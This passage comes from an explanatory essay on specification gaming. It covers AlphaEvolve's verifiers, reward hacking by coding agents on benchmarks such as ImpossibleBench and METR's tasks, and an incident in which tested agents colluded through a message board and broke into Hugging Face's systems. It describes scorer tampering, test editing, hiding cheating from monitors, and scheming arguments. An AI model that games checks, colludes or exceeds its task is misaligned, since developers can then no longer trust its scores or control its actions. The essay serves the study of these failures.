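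The early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones phrased their questions so that the cheap model sometimes repeated the function's formula in its reply. By the end, the highest-scoring programs got the model to do this fastest.

Georgiev and colleagues then treated every reply other than "yes" or "no" as "yes". This limited each reply to one bit of information and closed the leak. But the cheap model often answered difficult questions wrongly, and the final programs were less reliable than the researchers had hoped, though better than programs without access to language models. This repair was the least satisfactory, probably because part of the scoring environment was a language model, and nobody could prove anything about its answers.

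### Sound verifiers

A verifier is *sound* if it never credits an option with more than the option is worth. The gap X in U = V + X is then zero or negative for every option. Suppose that a search returns option a, and that b is any other option it scored. Then:

V(a) ≥ U(a) ≥ U(b)

The first step follows from soundness, and the second holds because the search returned the option with the highest score. The chosen option is therefore at least as good as its score, and a longer search can raise that guaranteed minimum but never lower it. This is the reverse of the optimizer's curse. The guarantee holds however the errors are distributed and however effective the search is at finding them.

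A search can choose badly even with a sound verifier, because the result can fall short of the best available option by as much as the verifier underrates that option. This happened with the budget for three goods, where the score overrated nothing. A useful verifier has to be sound and also score good solutions reasonably close to their true value.

#### Exact calculation

The simplest way to get a sound verifier is to restrict solutions to a form that a computer can check exactly. For problems about overlapping functions, Georgiev and colleagues settled on step functions, which are constant on each of many equal intervals. As a step function slides past a copy of itself, the overlap changes linearly between shifts that are whole multiples of the step width. The largest and smallest overlaps must therefore occur at those shifts or at the ends of the range, so a computer can account for every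 shift with a finite number of calculations. The researchers did not return to their first problem, but step functions improved the known bounds on several related ones. For one of these, another team had recently raised a lower bound to 0.9016, and AlphaEvolve raised it to 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps.

Other problems needed arithmetic that guards against rounding errors. The computer can store numbers as exact fractions, or it can use interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for each number so that the verifier can use whichever is less favourable. Both methods are slower than ordinary arithmetic. In a problem about where a function and its Fourier transform last change sign, the researchers compared a fast verifier that could be exploited with a slower, more reliable one based on fractions. AlphaEvolve improved on some published bounds for this problem but did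 not match the best one announced.

Exact scoring can also rule out good solutions. A verifier that counts how often points lie on lines must avoid rounding, because near misses don't count. Georgiev and colleagues therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes, which excludes some arrangements of points and lines.

A verifier can safely allow a small error when a theorem guarantees that an exact solution lies near any approximate one it accepts. The kissing problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. Its verifier added up the overlaps and accepted a total below about 10⁻²⁰, because an arrangement that close to correct can provably be turned into an exact one. The search found an arrangement of 593 spheres in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record. The first test for equal distances also had a small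 tolerance, but no theorem guaranteed an exact polygon near an approximate one. For some arrangements of points on a sphere, Georgiev and colleagues report high-precision candidates and leave the proof that an exact solution lies nearby for later work.

#### The sofa in the corridor

The paper's best example of a sound verifier is the one for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a sequence of shifts and rotations. The verifier started with a shape that filled the corridor, removed every point that left the corridor along the path, and used the remaining area as the score.

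If the scorer had checked only the positions listed in the path, a sofa could have passed through a wall between two of them. A path that gave only a starting and a finishing position would have skipped the corner. The researchers therefore broke the motion into very small steps and counted only the parts of the sofa they could prove stayed inside the corridor the whole way. For example, if a point travels at most a thousandth of a unit between two checks, and is more than a thousandth from every wall at both, it can't have left the corridor in between. A conservative score leaves out points closer to the wall, though they might have stayed inside too.

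The rigorous version took careful programming. Standard software for intersecting shapes was too slow, and its errors built up over thousands of steps in ways that were hard to control. So for the three-dimensional problem, the researchers represented the sofa as a cloud of points.

| Corridor | Best earlier sofa | AlphaEvolve's result |
|---|---|---|
| One corner | 2.2195 (Gerver's sofa, proved optimal) | Within 0.02 percent of it |
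| A left turn and a right turn | 1.6449 (Romik's sofa, not proved optimal) | Within 1.5 percent of it |
| Two turns in different planes, in three dimensions | About 1.77 | At least 1.81, probably about 1.84 |

The first row is a test of the method, because the answer was known. The third is probably a new record. The figure of 1.77 is Georgiev and colleagues' own estimate for the better of two earlier designs. The difference between 1.81 and 1.84 is roughly the amount lost to conservative verification, and it is smaller than the improvement over 1.77.

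#### Scores that guide the search

A sound verifier can still be hard to search against. In one problem, a program must arrange seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width so that every pair touches. It could get a point for each pair that touches and nothing for a near miss. This score is easy to interpret but gives almost no indication of which changes help. Georgiev and colleagues instead scored how far each pair was from touching, which made the search faster and more successful. But the continuous score also let the search exploit numerical inaccuracies with nearly parallel cylinders, so the researchers required all contacts to lie within a cube of side 100.

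With that restriction, AlphaEvolve found seven cylinders with a total error of around 10⁻²³ in two hours. An earlier team needed about four months of computing time for one of its solutions, but it also proved that an exact solution exists. With eight cylinders, the error never fell below 0.003, which suggests that seven is the maximum but doesn't prove it.

Once people trust the verifier, a disappointing score can also be informative. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues expected AlphaEvolve to confirm their description of which inequalities were true, but it couldn't find polynomials that violated some of the inequalities they had believed false. When they examined its best attempts, they realized they had overlooked the condition that the roots must add up to zero. They conjectured two stronger inequalities, and another mathematician later proved both.

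### What a finite test leaves open

A verifier can be right about every case it checks, but researchers may care about cases it doesn't check. The last problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a square grid while leaving exactly one cell uncovered in each row and column. An easy method uses 2n − 2 tiles on an n-by-n grid. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, so a 36-by-36 grid needs 45 tiles, while the easy method uses 70.

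Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that would work for every size n but scored it only on perfect squares. It found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares. When the researchers ran one of these on other sizes, it was optimal for some and clearly worse for others. The score covered only 45 of the sizes from 1 to 2,025, or about 2 percent.

This failure is milder than the loss of an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Doing well on a 36-by-36 grid doesn't require doing worse on a 37-by-37 one, so the score didn't reward making other sizes worse. But it didn't reward improving them either, and the construction that works for perfect squares isn't quite the best one for all n. Testing the program on more sizes would have been an easy remedy.

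More testing helps less when the question is about what happens as numbers grow without limit. In one problem, the goal was to find a set of numbers whose sums and products both take few different values, in arithmetic that wraps round at a prime. With primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets slightly better than the best known general rule would give. The verifier had counted correctly, but on closer analysis the researchers concluded that the advantage came from features that matter only at fairly small sizes. A billion is still small here because the relevant quantity grows like the logarithm of a logarithm.

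A proof can cover infinitely many cases. AlphaEvolve wrote general constructions for Kakeya sets, which are certain sets in finite geometry, and the verifier tested them on many large primes. A second AI system, Deep Think, then derived and proved formulas for their sizes. In one three-dimensional case, a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too difficult for this, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

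### How much human effort a verifier takes

Sound verifiers made the search productive. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 of the 67 problems, matched it in 36, and fell short in eight. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while the team took a day or two despite not being experts in many of the fields.

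According to Georgiev and colleagues, setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. That is not long, but the work needed people who could recognise an impossible score and work out why it had occurred. In the triangle problem and in their first problem, they could tell that something was wrong because the score broke a limit set by an existing theorem. On an open problem with no such limit, a false record might have looked like a discovery until somebody examined the object. They also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert in the problem.

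Problems of this kind have since become a way to measure AI systems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes a collection of problems that require difficult discoveries but whose proposed answers a deterministic program can check without formal proofs. A deterministic program gives the same result each time it checks the same answer, but that result can be wrong. The straight-line score for triangles was deterministic and was wrong in the same direction every time. The collection's value therefore depends on whether its verifiers are also sound.

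This remedy suits mathematics unusually well because the intended objective is often already exact. It is clear what it means for a sofa to fit through a corridor, and the hard part is computing the objective without overestimating it. Sims had no exact definition of walking, and someone who wants a helpful answer or a well-run hospital has no exact definition of those either. Software falls in between, since tests check a program's behaviour exactly on the inputs they include but, like the tiling score, usually cover only a small share of the cases that matter.

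## Coding agents that score without doing the task

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. Developers use suites of these tests to train and evaluate coding models, so passing the tests becomes the stated objective U. Like the tiling score, a suite covers only some of the cases that matter.

Suppose a function must say whether each whole number from 1 to 1,000 is prime, and ten tests check ten of those numbers. Of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, one in 1,024 passes every test. That leaves about 10²⁹⁸, only one of which is correct. Tests still work reasonably well for human programmers, because a person who makes a mistake in a prime checker will usually get some ordinary number wrong. Hardly anyone would hand in a program that stores the ten tested answers and guesses the rest, but a search guided only by test results scores that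 program as highly as a correct one.

### Agents that can reach the scorer

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands, read and change files, see the results and try again. In AlphaEvolve, the verifier received a mathematical object and returned a score, but a coding agent often works on a computer that also holds the tests, the scoring program and sometimes a reference solution. Its search space is every sequence of commands the computer will accept, including some that change the score directly, so even a sound verifier gives no protection if the agent can edit it.

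*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives several examples from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. The program also switched off a step that the scorer needed for accurate timing, so it seemed to take almost no time. In another task, o3 redefined equality so that any comparison with its output came out true. In a third, it replaced the evaluator with a version that always gave full marks.

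*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) sorts such tricks into four groups. A model can edit the tests, change how values are compared, write special cases for the tested inputs, or keep a hidden record, such as a count of calls, so that the same input can get different answers. In the paper's experiments, Anthropic's Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four methods.

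Internet access further enlarges the space of solutions an agent can find. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported in March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was taking a web-research test called BrowseComp. In two runs, the model worked out which test it was taking, found the encoded answers online and decoded them. In sixteen others, it tried to do this and failed.

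### How often models cheat

METR tested o3 before its release on two collections of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. It found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of HCAST runs and about 30 percent of RE-Bench runs, more than 43 times the rate. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward hacked in every run. METR suggests this is because o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may also have given o3 the idea. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and the software around the model was different.

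These rates are probably too low, because each of METR's detection methods missed some cases. METR looked for suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench and used another language model to flag suspicious HCAST runs, then checked the candidates by hand. On the same set of runs from an older Claude model, the language model found four cases and the search for high scores found three, with only two in common. If the two methods miss cases independently, the usual estimate of the total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, one more than they found between them. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small.

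METR also added instructions to one RE-Bench task and ran each version 20 times. The table gives the number of runs in which o3's first response described a plan to cheat. These counts were calculated from percentages that Rogero reproduces.

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
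| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| The result will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

Differences of this size could be due to chance, but the instructions clearly did not solve the problem. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. METR also says that people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

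#### Tasks with no honest solution

A high score on an ordinary benchmark may come from good work or from cheating, and someone has to read the run to tell which. ImpossibleBench removes this ambiguity by using tests that contradict the written instructions. Zhong and colleagues built it by altering the tests for tasks from LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and SWE-bench (bugs in large software projects). In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different answers to the same question. The researchers told models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any run that passed had broken the rules.

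GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. No task in these three sets could be passed honestly, so the difference can't come from how many the model could solve properly. The SWE-bench agents had more tools and a whole project to work in, which probably gave them more ways to cheat, though their prompts also differed somewhat.

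These percentages don't estimate how often GPT-5 cheats on normal work, where most tasks have an honest solution. They also count only successful cheating. A model that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as one that follows the instructions, so the rate partly measures skill at cheating.

#### Loopholes that researchers built on purpose

Researchers at Berkeley audited eight agent benchmarks in April 2026 and built exploits for them. The audit shows that the loopholes exist but not how often models use them, because a model attempting the task may not try anything close to what a determined person can find. For a developer who plans to train against such a benchmark, the existence of a loophole matters more than how often models use it, since a model can attempt the same task thousands of times during training, which can reinforce the first exploit that works.

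#### Counts from 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. According to CyberScoop, the five models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. They had to break into simulated computer systems to find hidden strings, within set rules. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating at 14.1 percent, which would be 67 runs.

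METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One of its figures concerns an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks. Another, given in URIBurner's automated summary of the report, covers successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. Rogero also cites two counts from outside METR. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. Transluce, a research organisation, searched transcripts of real work with coding agents for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review.

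| Source of the count | What it measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Attempts at early MirrorCode tasks in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat | about 80% |
| Cursor | Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs that retrieved a known solution | 63% |
| METR | Successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more that involved cheating | at least 16% |
| AISI | GPT-5.4's runs on cybersecurity tasks that involved cheating | 14.1% |
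| Transluce | Transcripts of real work with severe misconduct | nearly 2% |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking models because some count attempts, others count only successes, and their definitions of cheating differ. METR includes any strategy the task disallows, whereas Cursor counted solutions the agent had looked up. Looking up a published fix is a sensible way to repair a bug at work, and it counts as cheating on a benchmark only because the benchmark is meant to test whether the model can work out the fix. Only the Transluce figure comes from ordinary use, and it covers just the worst cases.

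AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Evaluators who rely on that reasoning to find cheating will therefore miss some of it. By contrast, METR found in 2025 that o3 described its tricks openly.

### An estimate that depends on how cheating counts

METR (2026) found in June that it could not reliably score GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR summarises a model's ability as a *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. For example, the model used intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. Its estimated time horizon changed by a factor of more than twenty depending on how METR treated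 the runs with cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The estimate is so sensitive because it depends on where the success rate crosses 50 percent, and few tasks are long enough to locate that point. Ten runs on 20-hour tasks might include three honest successes, three honest failures and four cases of cheating. The success rate would be 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if those runs are left out, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The estimated time horizon would then be below 20 hours, at 20 hours or above 20 hours, respectively.

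None of these methods shows how often the model could have done the task honestly, which is what METR wanted to know. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model never could have, and counting it as success assumes that it always could. Leaving the runs out can bias the estimate, because the model may cheat mostly where it is stuck, and it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

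METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on other benchmark results and the general trend. OpenAI had supplied some of those results and had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a piece of software with a specified weakness. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string called a flag, which serves as proof that it has broken in. The stated objective is to produce the correct flag, but the evaluation is meant to measure whether the agent can exploit the weakness.

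Many of the tasks (30 to 40 percent, the benchmark's creators estimate) were impossible because the specified weakness did not allow a break-in. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks, and it meant its agents to work separately and without internet access.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some, usually ones with impossible tasks, found they could leave messages for one another in an internal service they all used. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days, and about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95 percent of those involved were copies of an internal research model OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

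#### What the agents were looking for

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so this would have been enough. But the agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the following days looking for ways to make their flags look legitimately obtained, and for information about how the scorer worked.

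METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project, and that agents mainly hoped to learn about the scorer from records of other ExploitGym runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasizes attempts to look up solutions more. METR's explanation fits the later stages better, because many agents already had their flags and were confident that no honest solution existed, so an answer key would have added little. However, OpenAI describes an agent searching for solutions two days before the attack, and different agents may well have had different aims.

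The agents expected a stricter objective than the score OpenAI actually computed. They worked for days on the stricter one, and OpenAI reports that this did not improve their scores. Selection during the evaluation therefore can't explain the attack. A likelier explanation is that earlier training had rewarded similar behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed that training for its technical report, it found that agents had sometimes cheated by probing their surroundings and had been rewarded for it.

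#### Beyond the space the designers had in mind

The evaluation's designers pictured one agent working on one piece of software in a closed environment. The agents could also ask other agents for help, tamper with the records of their own runs, and enter the systems of outside companies. OpenAI had treated these actions as outside the task, but they were possible from the start, just as the boat in CoastRunners could always enter the lagoon.

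Communication also expanded the search. If 1,200 agents work separately, their best result is roughly what one would expect from the best of 1,200 independent attempts. Agents that share their findings can start from the best result so far, as AlphaEvolve's later programs do, and they can divide the work. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached. Part of the reason is that some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, to get information for the others. Other agents recruited them, often choosing ones that had little budget left or expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway.

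Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the message board still joined in, according to METR.

METR's counts are more reliable than its account of the agents' motives. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model made mistakes, tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and had taken part in the incident. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

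The evaluation also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI reported that, in preliminary experiments after the incident, its production software and instructions could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. This figure describes how large the reduction can be, so the typical effect may be smaller.

### Whether more pressure means more cheating

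The first systematic evidence on this came from simulations. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on deliberately flawed rewards in four environments, including traffic control and a video game. They varied the agents' network size, training length, action precision and observation quality. More capable agents often earned a higher stated reward and a lower true one. In one traffic example, where the stated reward was average speed, agents with small networks let cars join the motorway. Agents with larger networks held the joining cars back, which kept the rest of the traffic fast but made the average journey longer. Some of these changes in behaviour appeared suddenly as capability increased, so tests on a slightly weaker agent would not have revealed them.

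For coding agents, the evidence is less tidy because researchers seldom vary one thing at a time.

#### Training steps

OpenAI used language models to review the reasoning of agents at different stages of a training run that contributed to the internal model behind the Hugging Face incident. Out-of-bounds probing became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward, and training then reinforced this behaviour.

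This is close to direct evidence for the mechanism, since OpenAI could see both the reward and the later increase. But OpenAI chose this training run because of what the model did afterwards, and it tuned its review to find the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident. Other training runs may show a weaker trend. Rogero cites one independent result, the Qwen team's plot of coding scores against training steps, with and without a block on cheating. Rogero treats the plot as some evidence that successful cheating during training leads to more cheating.

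#### Attempts and reasoning effort

Zhong and colleagues compared giving agents one submission with giving them up to ten. In the second setup, agents were told after each failed submission which tests they had failed. Averaged over all the models, the pass rate on normal SWE-bench tasks rose from 80 to 83 percent, and cheating on the conflicting versions rose from 33 to 38 percent.

The increase is much smaller than the best-of-n formula predicts, because the formula assumes that submissions are independent. If each submission had a 33 percent chance of cheating, the chance of cheating at least once in ten independent submissions would be 1 − 0.67¹⁰, or about 98 percent. Whether a run ends in cheating must therefore depend mostly on the model and the task, not on luck from one submission to the next.

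OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part in the message board. More reasoning gives an agent more time both to find a loophole and to run out of legitimate approaches to try, and the comparison doesn't separate these two effects.

#### Difficult tasks

Difficulty has the strongest link with cheating in the Hugging Face data. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These were 22 percent of the tasks, but they made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. That makes an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

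(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The 22 percent figure is lower than the paper's estimate of 30 to 40 percent for impossible tasks. One possible reason is that OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, so models may have "solved" some impossible tasks by another route.

Rogero cites a similar result from a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, in which models that don't cheat on standard tasks may start cheating again on harder versions. As with the Outcome Pump, a search is more likely to return a bad route to a high score when good routes are rarer, and an impossible task has only bad routes.

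But an impossible task doesn't always lead to cheating. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9 percent of the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks. Cheating also requires a loophole the model can reach and instructions that don't discourage using it.

#### Stronger models

Studies disagree on whether stronger models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on SWE-bench tasks, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a 2025 LessWrong post, found less of this behavior in both the newer Claude Opus 4 and the older Claude 3.5 than in Claude 3.7. Cursor's report found more cheating in stronger models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. SpecBench, a 2026 benchmark of long coding tasks, found less reward hacking overall in more capable models.

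Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. A stronger model can solve more problems honestly, which reduces its need to cheat, but it is also better at making a cheat work. ImpossibleBench tasks have no honest solutions, so only the second effect can appear there. On a benchmark where most tasks are solvable, the first effect may be larger.

Developers also train their models not to cheat, though some put more effort into it than others. A newer model that cheats less may show that this training works, and not every such result means that cheating has become harder to see. But the Claude results from 2025 have not been followed by a steady decline in cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on the early MirrorCode tasks, although Rogero cites no published comparison that ran the older models on the same tasks.

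The evidence therefore supports a link with training and with difficulty better than it supports a general rule that stronger models cheat more.

### What reduces cheating

The most direct remedy is to shrink the search space. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell to almost zero, but models also did worse on the normal tasks, because programmers use tests to learn what the software should do. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance and stopped agents from editing them. Agents could still write special cases for the tests or redefine comparisons, so read-only access helped most with models that relied on editing tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1.

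Instructions and a way to ask for human help can also make a large difference. The table uses the conflicting versions of the tasks. The strict prompt for LiveCodeBench told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. To ask for human help, the model could submit a phrase that ended the run.

| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose prompt to strict prompt | LiveCodeBench | 92% to 1% | over 85% to 33% |
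| Loose prompt to strict prompt | SWE-bench | 66% to 54% | not given |
| Adding a way out | SWE-bench | 54% to 9% | 49% to 12% |

METR's instructions to o3 had almost no effect, perhaps because they forbade cheating without offering an alternative. Letting a model report a broken task gives it an acceptable way to finish without passing. However, Claude Opus 4.1 used this option much less, so its effectiveness depends on the model. The option is also hard to use in training, because a model rewarded for giving up may learn to give up on tasks it could have solved.

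Another approach is to have a second model look for cheating. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, such monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. Monitors are useful for deciding which runs a person should read. Making them part of the reward is riskier, because U then becomes "pass the tests without alerting the monitor", and any cheating the monitor misses still gets full reward. METR cites experiments in which strong training against a monitor taught models to evade it. METR would prefer developers to use the monitor to find faults in the scorer and fix them instead of punishing the model.

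For the same reason, METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning, had caught incidents through its monitoring, and had shared them with METR. METR says it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved far less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. An outside evaluator can't distinguish that from real improvement by testing only the finished model, and would need access to the developer's training and monitoring records.

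## Whether the argument applies to trained neural networks

Best-of-n and AlphaEvolve both score finished options and keep the best ones. Training a coding agent instead means making many thousands of small changes to a single neural network. Some researchers conclude that the mathematics of choosing the highest score is a poor guide to what training produces. They doubt that training finds most of the unintended solutions that exist, or that a trained network goes on to pursue its score.

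### How gradient descent reaches a solution

A network's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside it. A large language model has billions of them. *Gradient descent* calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score on a batch of examples, moves every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats. PPO and other policy gradient methods apply this to the model's own attempts at a task, so an attempt the model never makes has no effect on the weights.

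The earlier example with three answers shows how much this can matter. C was the worst answer but had the highest stated score, 0.64 against 0.62 for A, and the model gave it only 2 percent of the time. Suppose each answer has a single weight, its probability is proportional to e raised to that weight, and training follows the exact gradient of the average stated score. Each step then changes an answer's weight in proportion to:

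probability of the answer × (its stated score − the average stated score)

The average starts at 0.552, so the product is 0.033 for A and 0.0018 for C. A's weight therefore rises about 19 times as fast, although C scores higher. As A becomes more probable, C's probability falls to about 0.2 percent and expected true quality reaches almost 0.90, which is higher than with best-of-n or a quantilizer.

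C still overtakes A eventually because its score is slightly higher, but this takes several hundred times as many steps as A needed to reach 90 percent. Most developers would have stopped long before then. A larger score advantage for C would shorten the delay. In a real network, answers also share weights, so a step that makes one answer more likely changes the probability of many others.

In *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, Manheim applies Abram Demski's distinction between *selection* and *control* to gradient descent. A selection process can try many options before anyone has to commit to one, like a company that builds test rockets and keeps the best design. A control process gets a single run and steers as it goes, like the guidance system of a rocket in flight. Manheim places gradient descent between the two but much closer to selection, because it assesses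 one point, uses the gradient to pick the next, and can discard all the points it has tried.

Manheim also warns that "lots of search time alone" doesn't indicate extremal results. A long search may only mean that the problem is hard or the method inefficient, so the number of training steps isn't comparable to n in best-of-n. He would worry more about extreme input values or a score far above most of the search space, especially on a tall and narrow peak. These signs can be faint, though, as in CoastRunners, where the boat agent scored only 20 percent higher than human players.

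### Many networks fit the same data

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticises an argument about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had set out this argument in a report. The argument is that many goals could lead an AI to scheme, while only fairly specific goals would make it behave well sincerely. There are therefore "more" schemers among the networks that score highly, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

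Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to *overfitting*, which means learning the training examples without the pattern behind them. Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 problems out of 100 million. Any function that gets those 992 right fits the data, whatever it does with the rest. The share of such functions that also get more than half of the other sums right is too small for standard software to compute, but it is roughly one in a number with 185 million zeros. Networks do learn to add, which they would never do if training picked at random from the functions that fit.

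Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training networks to do badly on examples outside the training set. These networks classified the training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new data, and their weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds. The same kind of network, trained with ordinary gradient descent, reached 98.5 percent accuracy on new data. Larger networks can represent more of these bad functions, but Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones.

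*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) argues that it is a mistake to infer that something is likely because it can happen in many ways. That inference assumes that every way is equally probable. The paper illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how often a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer depends on how the chord is chosen. It is one third if someone joins two random points on the circle, one half if they pick a random point along a radius as the chord's midpoint, and one quarter if they pick the midpoint at random from the whole disc.

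This objection is weak for best-of-n. The candidates come from a model that developers can sample from, so the chance of drawing a rare, overrated answer is well defined. To estimate the equivalent chance for gradient descent, we need to know which networks it tends to reach.

Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay defended a different counting argument, which counts the settings of a network's weights that produce each function. Simple functions correspond to more settings than complicated ones do. If 20 bits describe a network and a simple rule fixes 5 of them, the other 15 can take any of 32,768 values. A rule that fixes 15 bits leaves only 32 possibilities, so a random setting is 1,024 times as likely to follow the simple rule. This argument correctly predicts that networks generalise. The concern is that the simplest goal consistent with good training scores may not be the one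 the developers intended.

Another commenter doubted that counting the options adds anything once one has weighted them by simplicity, and pointed to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level, and it learned to run right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem, although countless strange rules would have fitted those episodes too. This is encouraging evidence that training can easily correct a goal, but the developers had to know to vary the coin's position.

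#### Ties and higher scores

In the addition and coin examples, the intended and unintended solutions get the same training score, so the bias of gradient descent determines which one the network learns. That bias is valuable because it could lead a coding model to learn a general method for checking whether a number is prime, even when a stored list of ten answers would pass the same ten tests.

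The lagoon loop scored more than a proper race. When training samples both the intended and the unintended solution, and the unintended one scores higher, the updates favour it. A bias towards simple or familiar solutions may only delay this, as with answer C. The bias gives lasting protection only if it keeps the model from ever trying the unintended solution.

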